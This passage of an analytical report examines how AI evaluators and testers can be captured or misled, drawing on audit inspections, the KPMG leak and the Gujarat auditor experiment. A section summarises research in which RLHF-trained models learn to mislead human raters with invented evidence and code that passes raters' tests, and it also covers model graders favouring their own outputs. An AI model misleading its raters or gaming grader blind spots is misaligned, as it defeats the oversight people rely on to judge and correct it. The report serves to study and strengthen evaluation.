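Confidential reporting therefore suits capture by dependence better than capture by optimization. An analyst who changes a verdict after a call from the client knows about the call and can report it. But dependence can also influence evaluators without anyone noticing. The testing firm's staff, who left a kind of attack out of their next tests because it had caused so much argument, might sincerely say they did it to save time.

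### Who could notice instead

Several groups are better placed than the misled rater to notice a captured evaluator, and each has its own reason to keep quiet:

- Second reviewers see where their verdicts differ from the first rater's. If their employer ranks them by how often they agree with colleagues, reporting a widespread error lowers their own score. They need pay that does not depend on agreement, and a record of disagreements that a team leader cannot edit.
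- Domain experts, such as the pharmacist, can recognise a wrong answer that looks right to everyone else. A confidentiality agreement may stop them from describing it to outsiders. They need written permission to show the relevant material to a named recipient outside the company.
- A developer's evaluation staff can compare training scores with accuracy on questions kept out of training, and they see findings before and after editing. In California they have the best protection of anyone on this list, but it should also cover evaluator failures that are neither unlawful nor catastrophic.
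- Outside evaluation firms know when a client asks for a change. They risk their next contract and their access to the next model. They need the right to publish the fact that a developer requested a change, and a contract that prevents the developer from cutting off access in response.
- Contractors who rate outputs may see the instructions change, or hear colleagues joke about which answers always pass. A staffing firm need not dismiss them, because it can just stop offering them work. They need the legal protection that employees have, and a channel that hides their names from both the staffing firm and the developer.

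*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state's lawmakers to protect whistleblowers and to give outside evaluators safe harbours, meaning protection from legal action over honest testing. California's SB 53 includes a version of the whistleblower protection but no safe harbour. It makes retaliation easier to prove for employees, but not for contractors who stop getting work. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

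A single channel is unlikely to serve all these people. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, according to Wei and Heim. They also cite an emergency-department study in which medical staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. For AI evaluators, a confidential channel for raters and reviewers could run alongside a public one such as FLARE-AI, provided that the operators share the information each needs.

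Removing names will protect AI evaluators less well than it protects pilots. One pilot's account is hard to trace among so many, but a developer may have only three pharmacists who re-check doses. A careful recipient could ask the developer for a random sample of all approved medical answers, rather than asking about the 14 answers by item number, and have another pharmacist check the sample. This would test the claim without pointing to its author. The recipient could also hold back any public lesson until it had similar reports from several developers. These precautions take time, and the pharmacist has only three weeks between her conversation with the team leader and the start of training.

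## Inspecting evaluators who depend on those they judge

A reporting channel works only if someone notices a fault and decides to report it. An inspector reviews some of an evaluator's finished work without waiting for a complaint. American financial auditors have faced such inspections for more than twenty years. Much like firms that test AI models, they judge companies that are also their customers. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress kept that arrangement but required inspections. Researchers in India tried a more drastic change and stopped companies from choosing their own auditors.

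### How the American inspectors work

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects an audit firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. The board inspected 171 firms in 2024 and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Firms have no say in which audits the board reviews. It picks most because they look risky, for instance if the company has just merged with another, and others at random so that no audit team can count on avoiding review.

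After the firm has signed its opinion, inspectors choose a few areas of the accounts and review the firm's work on them rather than repeat the audit. They read the working papers, which are the firm's record of what it tested and concluded, and interview the people who did the work. Suppose a retailer reports goods worth $400 million in 30 warehouses, and its auditor accepted the retailer's own count without visiting any warehouse. The inspectors would ask what evidence supported the figure. If the answer didn't satisfy them, they would send the firm a written comment, and the firm could reply before the board decided what to publish.

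Part I.A of the published report contains the most serious findings, those where the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with such a finding. The board publishes criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm has not addressed them within 12 months. In 2024 the board ruled on the fixes that followed 101 inspection reports, and in about a third of these cases it found at least one fix inadequate.

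### What the deficiency rate measures

The rate counts unsupported opinions, not false accounts. The auditor who never visited a warehouse may still be right about the goods in it. After a finding, firms often do the missing work, which may confirm the original opinion or uncover a serious misstatement.

The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a statement from the auditors' own association, stresses this point, noting that only one of the 312 audits by the six largest firms inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. Of those audits, 39 had a Part I.A finding, so nearly all the findings concerned accounts that, as far as anyone knows, were right. But an audit is a safeguard, and an unsupported opinion means the safeguard was not working, even if the accounts were right. If a testing firm tries three prompts and declares that a model can't help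 with a cyberattack, it may be correct, but nobody should rely on its report.

The association's other objection is stronger. Because the board chooses audits largely by risk, the rate may not represent a firm's work as a whole or be comparable between firms or from year to year. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, and evidence is lacking in 30 per cent of the 100 risky ones and 5 per cent of the 900 ordinary ones. The true rate is 7.5 per cent. If inspectors pick 38 risky audits and 26 ordinary ones, they will find about 13 deficient audits out of 64, or 20 per cent. If they pick 8 risky and 56 ordinary audits the next year, they will find about 5, or 8 per cent, although the firm has not changed.

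The board could remove this ambiguity by publishing the results of its random audits separately, but it would need many of them. With 64 random audits and a true rate of 7.5 per cent, chance alone could put the measured rate anywhere between about 1 and 14 per cent.

### What happened when plants could no longer choose their auditors

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor had to visit three times, measure the plant's chimney emissions and wastewater, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules sensibly limited each team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and they let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

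Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these safeguards had achieved little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

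- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, which repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings at the same spot, typically ten days later. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

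To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each reading with its back-check:

$$\Delta_p = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{back-check reading}}{\text{standard deviation of the back-check readings}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely readings of pollutant *p* usually vary, and dividing by it makes readings of smoke and sewage comparable. The researchers averaged these scores for water and for air, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks.

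Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The results were particularly striking for dust from boiler chimneys, where auditors had put 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit and the back-checks put 59 per cent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks, were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, which is low enough to pass without looking suspiciously good.

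Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. According to the back-checks, about 44 per cent of readings were over the limit, so the false approval rate, meaning the share of over-limit readings that auditors passed, was roughly 65 per cent. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, which by the same calculation gives a false approval rate of about 14 per cent.

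In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied, so incompetence cannot explain the old results. Some false reporting continued under the new system, however. For dust, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings still lay just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Part of that gap comes from a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, since most of the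 reduction was at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these had the most to lose from an honest report.

The experiment tested the four parts only as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The parts probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would get more work even under back-checks. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. And an auditor would have to invent results if the fee didn't cover the laboratory work.

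### When the evaluator knows what the inspector will read

Inspection and back-checks both rely on surprise. In its 2013 inspections the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits by KPMG, one of the four largest firms. KPMG badly wanted better results and hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the team that inspected it. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, reports that Sweet arrived in May 2015 with the confidential list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. He testified that a superior told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

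That list came too late to be much use, because KPMG had already locked most of the files. In March 2016 an inspector who was angry about a missed promotion phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had signed its opinions on them, but auditing standards gave firms 45 days to put the final file in order. Senior staff used that time to review and revise the working papers for seven banks among the 13. They told colleagues this was part of a routine programme.

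The inspectors then had no criticism of how KPMG had audited banks' general allowance for bad loans, a longstanding weakness of the firm, and cited two of the reviewed audits as examples of good work. After the scheme came to light, the board inspected ten other KPMG bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the work on loan losses in six of them.

The scheme came to light because a KPMG partner raised concerns, not because an inspection found it. In early 2017 Sweet warned the partner that one of her audits was about to be inspected, and the partner suspected that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached management, which told the regulator. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread cheating on its training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

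The criminal cases mostly collapsed. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* explains that an appeals court had held in another case that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the wire-fraud law. A judge then threw out convictions in the KPMG case, including those of people who had pleaded guilty. For punishing leaks of inspection plans for AI testers, a specific rule would therefore be more reliable than general fraud law.

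KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of signing. A tighter rule would be practical for AI testing. A testing firm could deposit a copy of every test record with an outside custodian as the tests run, so that comparing the two copies would reveal any later change.

### From 20 to 8 per cent in a year

Inspection can also fail if the inspector becomes too lenient, and outsiders may be unable to tell. On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections. The table combines counts from Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* with earlier rates from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

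| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 37% | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 26% | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 18% | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| All four | 26% | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |

The PCAOB's leadership and budget were changing at the same time. The SEC's chair pushed out the PCAOB's chair in July 2025 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). On 30 January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner, as chair, along with three other new members. It also approved a 2026 PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*).

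Luck is easy to rule out. A standard test divides the change in the rate by the amount that such a change would typically vary through chance:

$$z = \frac{0.196 - 0.078}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.196 \times 0.804}{255} + \dfrac{0.078 \times 0.922}{256}}} \approx 3.93$$

If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a change this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 12,000 times. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, gives odds of 1 in 14,000 in the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). The same formula gives his figure if the rates are rounded to 20 and 8 per cent and each year has 256 audits. The calculation assumes that audits were selected at random and in the same way both years. It does not show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient or the selected audits were less risky.

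The firms credit better audits, and EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The timing gives this account some support. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) quotes the acting chair, George Botic, in September 2025 as certain that rates were coming down again. PCAOB's *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch, the Financial Statement Auditor Is Indispensable* reports that by December early results for the other firms inspected yearly had also improved. The four firms' combined rate had also been as low as 12 per cent in 2020, so 8 per cent is not extraordinary.

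EY's own forecast is stronger evidence. Bloomberg Government's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reported that on 1 October 2025, four months before the SEC named the new board, EY predicted that fewer than 10 per cent of its inspected audits would be found deficient. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits, so EY expected at most 6 deficient ones, down from 18 the year before. The published number was 3. If the forecast reflected what inspectors had already told the firm, the new board could have removed at most about 3 audits from the deficient count, and the rest of the fall happened before it arrived.

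Kramer suspects that the regulator contributed to the fall in the rate. Improvement usually slows as a rate approaches zero, but here it sped up, and he calculates that earlier trends pointed to 14 or 17 per cent. He also noticed that the four reports had different dates, though all four had carried the same date a year earlier. The board dated the Deloitte and KPMG reports 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board, and it can then ask the SEC to review the final version. Kramer thinks successful challenges to the board are the most likely reason the dates differed. He admits that this is speculation about a secret process, but he finds it even more speculative to credit the whole fall to better work at four firms at once.

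Firms do sometimes take findings to the SEC. The PCAOB (2026) announced that it had updated one inspection report after an SEC decision, but did not explain what had changed. Kramer also found it strange that the board published no explanation of such good results in August. The board has since published one. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an October staff report that found continued improvement across a broad range of firms. But the report comes from the PCAOB, whose own strictness is in question.

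EY accounted for half of the total decline, and its forecast makes it hard to blame the new board for most of that firm's fall. The forecast does not rule out more lenient inspections, though. Inspectors did part of their work after the old chair had left, when their own jobs and budget were under threat, and they may have given firms the benefit of the doubt more often or picked easier audits.

An international survey of regulators found problems in 35 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 34 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The audits were by members of the six largest international networks, to which the American firms also belong. If new technology had improved the networks' audits everywhere, the figure should have fallen. The comparison is rough because the national firms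 in a network are largely separate businesses, regulators differ in what they count as a finding, and the survey includes the United States. Still, it suggests that something specific to the United States changed, which could be either the auditors or their regulator.

The cause of the fall is unknown. Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would show whether the board or the SEC removed findings, but the law keeps the drafts secret. Kramer points out that the companies' audit committees can ask their auditors for the drafts, and that Congress probably could too. To find out whether the inspectors had become lenient, a separate team could re-inspect a random sample of the 256 audits without knowing the first verdicts. The working papers needed for this should still exist.

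Future comparisons may be harder because the new board plans to examine firms' systems of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits. Logothetis argues that a sound system produces good audits consistently. That may be true, but the deficiency rate showed a change that outsiders could question, and a judgment about a firm's governance and culture gives them much less evidence to examine.

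### How dependent AI testers are

An organisation that tests AI models usually needs more from the developer than an auditor needs from its client. A public company must have an audit, and its auditor can refuse to sign if the company withholds the books. An AI developer can generally decide whether outsiders test a model, who tests it and on what terms.

A tester funded by donations doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but it still needs the developer to give it access to the next model. The developer may also control publication, as OpenAI could with METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the tester is honest, readers see only the findings that such terms allow.

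Existing independence standards address parts of this problem. OpenAI's 2025 policy and the AI Evaluator Forum's 2026 open letter set conditions on how testers are paid. The EU's 2025 code of practice calls for qualified independent evaluators to test companies' most capable models, with exceptions, including one for a company that searches for such an evaluator and finds none. The policy and the letter bind only those who choose to follow them, and all three documents let the developer pick its tester.

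Auditing has stricter rules, but it has never solved that last problem either. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits what other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no country whose laws had fundamentally changed private auditors' incentives. AI developers would probably resist such a change just as hard.

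### Random assignment

Suppose three firms can test a model's hacking ability, and a developer awards one of them a $1 million contract each year. A firm that writes a favourable report has a 90 per cent chance of winning the next contract, while a firm that writes an unfavourable one has a 50 per cent chance. An unfavourable report therefore costs the firm $400,000 in expected income. If a lottery picks the tester every year, each firm has a one in three chance whatever the last report contained, so an unfavourable report does not reduce the firm's expected income.

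The lottery needs separate lists of qualified testers for skills such as biology and computer security. Someone other than the developers must keep these lists, or a developer could have a harsh tester removed. In Gujarat the regulator certified the auditors. With only a handful of firms on each list, organisers would also have to make sure a firm can survive a year or two without being drawn.

The tester who wins the draw must also get the access any other tester would have had, which means the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched off, for a period fixed in advance, and with a right to publish. Otherwise the developer could withhold information from a tester it didn't want, and testers would depend on developers again. Developers can fairly object that a tester they don't know might leak valuable secrets, but security checks before the draw would meet much of that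 objection. A neutral person, rather than the developer's lawyers, could settle disputes over what to remove from the published report.

Even then, a tester's employees may hope to work for the developer. Sweet's move to KPMG shows how valuable such a recruit can be to the inspected firm. A rule could bar people who have tested a developer's models from joining that developer for a year or two, and from bringing any test material with them when they do join.

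### Pooled funding

Developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay the testers. The PCAOB gets most of its money this way. Thomson Reuters reports a levy of $280.3 million on public companies and $25.7 million on brokers for 2026. A company that dislikes an inspection report cannot withhold its share.

But the levy did not protect the PCAOB's budget from the SEC, which approves it and has cut it. Paying testers from a pooled fund makes them depend on whoever controls the fund instead of on the developer. If a government controls it, an administration friendly to the industry can reduce testing by cutting the budget, without changing any findings. Setting the budget for several years at a time would make such cuts slower and more visible. The fund could also keep a reserve that no single official can withhold.

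The size of the fee matters as much as its source. In Gujarat the new fee was almost twice what plants had been paying, because the old price did not cover the work. This suggests a simple check for anyone judging an AI tester, which is to compare the staff time and computing the promised tests would need with the fee and the time allowed. If the tests need four specialists for six weeks and the contract pays for two people for ten days, some of the tests are probably superficial, even if the firm is independent. A well-funded tester may, however, do some of the work at its own expense.

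### Back-checks on a testing firm

AI tests are in one respect easier to back-check than chimney emissions, because a developer can preserve a model exactly as it was, while a chimney's smoke may differ ten days later. The second team would need the preserved model, the tester's tools and instructions, and the complete record of each attempt.

Rerunning the tests would often miss the kind of capture that matters. The testing firm in the first section reclassified five of the 12 successes in its 200 attempts, which cut the success rate from 6 to 3.5 per cent. A model's behaviour varies between attempts, so a second team that made 200 new attempts could easily get either figure by chance. By the rule of thumb used earlier for medical complications, each team would need about 1,160 attempts to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

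A second team that reads the records of the original 200 attempts doesn't have this problem, because it judges the same events. If it doesn't know the first verdicts, it may classify ten attempts as successful, accept the developer's two reasonable objections, and find that three reclassifications have no good explanation. The reading takes a few days.

Re-reading cannot reveal tests that the firm never ran, such as a kind of attack it left out of its next round. To catch these omissions, the back-checkers would have to choose some tests themselves and compare the firm's test plan with its plans for earlier models. They should also ask for a reason whenever the firm drops a kind of test that produced bad news.

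Honest testers can disagree more about an AI model than about dust levels. Gujarat had a legal dust limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre and a standard way to measure it, whereas METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Paying testers to agree with a back-check could therefore reward them for guessing the second team's preferences. A safer approach would be to have testers write down their counting rules before seeing any results, and to pay for accuracy only where those rules give a clear answer.

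The back-checkers must also be independent. The colleges in Gujarat were not allowed to audit the plants in the study, so they could not win customers there. Universities or government institutes could do the back-checks for AI, as long as they do not also sell tests to developers. There are still far fewer major assessments of AI models than company audits, so the back-checkers could look at every assessment and keep secret only which records they will read.

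An experiment like Gujarat's would be hard to copy directly because there are not hundreds of AI developers to divide into two groups. Instead, the organisers could divide the tests. For each new model, they could randomly split 400 attempts evenly between a firm the developer chose and a firm drawn by lot, with both following the same written rules. One model would provide little evidence, but six would give each side 1,200 attempts, about enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 6 and 3.5 per cent. If the chosen firms kept finding fewer dangerous abilities than the assigned ones, it would be hard for developers to attribute the difference to chance.

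## Re-checking the scores that train AI systems

A testing firm writes a few reports a year, so a second team can read all the material behind one of them. The raters and model graders that score answers during training can produce more than a thousand scores for a single training step, and the model changes in response. Anyone re-checking these scores has to use samples and keep taking new ones as training goes on.

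### How training affected human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were the first to clearly measure how training on human feedback affects the people who judge the result. They asked raters to judge a language model's outputs from before and after that training. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

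The researchers knew the right verdicts because three to five readers without a time limit had settled each question, and a program counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. The 35 people who rated questions and the 10 who rated programs earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

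Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose in all three set-ups:

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; a reward model built from votes on Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
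| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate covers verdicts on both right and wrong outputs. Random guessing would have been wrong 50 per cent of the time, so at 58.5 per cent the raters did worse than chance. The last column is the false approval rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so that a change in the model's accuracy could not distort the comparison.

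The raters put in as much effort after the model's training as before, still using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on programs. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater thought of. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model misled raters far less.

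In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran part of the question-answering experiment and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the part with human raters.

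A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to read it. That describes some raters fairly, but it doesn't explain why the model should also have to answer without the text. The experiment is good evidence that raters do much worse once training has rewarded arguments for sounding convincing, but it tells us little about how often this happens when a developer trains carefully. The programming result is more reliable. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

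A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that training could raise approval while making answers less honest. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. The trained model also used more weasel words, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### What model graders get wrong

A model grader doesn't run out of time after three minutes, but it has its own biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that recent language models hardly favour an answer for its position on the page any more, although all five 2026 models in the comparison still favoured longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured only a tiny preference for length in 21 graders, so the size of that bias seems to depend on the test.

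Graders' preference for their own work has not faded. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. A model that puts its own answer first may simply have written the best one, so the researchers compared different graders' rankings of the same answer:

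$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average rank from the other seven graders} - \text{rank from the answer's own author}$$

If the other models rank an answer 4.2nd on average and the model that wrote it ranks it 3rd, the self-preference is 1.2 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric made almost no difference. On a sample of 200 questions, telling the graders who had written each answer reduced self-preference slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so hiding names doesn't eliminate it. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which graders were right.

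Graders also favour answers from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models and never let a model judge its own output. An answer won 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader in its own family than from the other graders. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since graders found text from their own family easier to predict. The usual measure of this bias compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for others. That measure made Qwen, the strongest family, look heavily biased and Yi, the weakest, look impartial, although the two had the same bias after adjusting for quality.

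These comparisons only measure graders against each other. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks where a program can check each rubric item. When an output failed an item, a grader could be more than 50 per cent more likely to mark it as passed if the grader had written the output. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A developer that grades its new model with an older one from the same family may therefore get inflated scores even if nobody has applied pressure.

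Whether a grader's mistakes spread through training depends on their pattern. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a grader accepted scattered wrong answers, the model memorised them, but this had little effect on its answers to new questions. A consistent mistake about one kind of question did far more damage. One strict grader rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training with this grader, the model refused to answer 98 per cent of new questions about such capitals, all of which it had answered correctly before training. The problem was not visible in its overall accuracy or its rate of refusals. A re-check should therefore sort errors by kind and look for wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals.

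### The procedure

The Gujarat back-checks repeated the auditors' readings at the same chimneys. A re-check of raters or model graders can follow the same logic:

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the evaluator approved, and another of those it rejected. Draw extra cases from rare or dangerous kinds of question.
2. Remove the first verdict and anything that identifies the version of the model. Shuffle the two samples together, so that the second reviewer can't assume that an output has already passed.
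3. Give the outputs to a second reviewer who has more to go on than the first, such as an hour instead of three minutes, a search engine, a program that runs the code, or the true answer.
4. Calculate the false approval rate, both overall and for each kind of question.
5. Repeat this at regular checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

The third step matters most, because a second reviewer with the same three minutes would accept the same invented evidence. *ContextRL* (2026) tested graders on answers that reached the right result through faulty reasoning. Graders with more reference information identified more of these answers as faulty.

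The rejected outputs are necessary because the false approval rate is a share of all bad outputs, including those the evaluator caught. Suppose a rater approves 8,000 of 10,000 outputs and rejects 2,000. The second reviewer finds that 10 per cent of the sampled approvals are bad, and that 90 per cent of the sampled rejections really are bad. That implies 800 bad outputs among the approvals and 1,800 among the rejections:

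$$\text{false approval rate} = \frac{800}{800 + 1{,}800} \approx 31\%$$

The share of approvals that are wrong, 10 per cent here, takes less work to measure but depends on the quality of the model. If the model produced half as many bad outputs, this share would fall below 5 per cent even though the rater still passed 31 per cent of them. The share can therefore fall while the rater is getting worse, if the model is improving.

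Second reviewers make mistakes too. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. If a reviewer recognises a share *s* of bad approvals and wrongly overturns a share *f* of good ones, the true share of wrong approvals is

$$x = \frac{\text{share overturned} - f}{s - f}$$

If a reviewer recognises 80 per cent of bad approvals (*s*), wrongly overturns 5 per cent of good ones (*f*) and overturns 12.5 per cent of all approvals, then the true share of bad approvals is 10 per cent. The organisation can estimate *s* and *f* by giving the reviewer some outputs whose quality it already knows.

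Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, tracked the false approval rate through training. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, is slow, so they trained model graders to predict its verdicts. As training went on, the share of invalid proofs accepted rose from 17.8 to 28.9 per cent for a two-stage grader and from 37.0 to 74.1 per cent for a simpler one. The model may have learned to exploit the graders, or its remaining mistakes may have become harder to spot as it improved. Either way, the graders' initial accuracy was a poor guide to their later accuracy.

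The second reviewer's standards can also shift between checkpoints. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. The models improved so much that a typical late one would have been expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical early one, yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before. They judged the same pairs of unchanged models more harshly over time. Individual ratings can also be erratic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content had received ratings across the whole scale. An organisation can allow for both problems by including the same few dozen old outputs, unmarked, in every batch, because any change in the verdicts on them must come from the reviewer.

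### Why agreement between raters is not enough

Many organisations check their raters by measuring how often they agree, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. High agreement shows that raters apply the same standard, but that standard may be wrong, as when the same fake citation fools two raters. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programming raters agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.63) than with the truth (0.49).

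Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. If *n* graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much information as this number of independent graders:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

However many graders an organisation adds, this number can't exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, did the same for other panels:

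| Panel | Graders | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's nine graders judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99 per cent. The answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, and some items are debatable, so a few of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

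The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right on 91 to 93 per cent of items, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. Choosing graders from different companies did not help much, because their errors were about as similar as those of models from the same company. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones made the panel more independent.

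A panel of graders can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members, although Kohli's did no better than its best member. When graders disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreements are good cases for an expert to review. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the graders are right. Yue and Vance had five graders vote on their question about former capitals, and the majority still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers.

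### How many outputs to re-check

The sample size depends on what the organisation wants to find. It needs 299 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 1 per cent of them, by the calculation behind the rule of three. If the reviewer recognises the fault only 80 per cent of the time, it needs 373.

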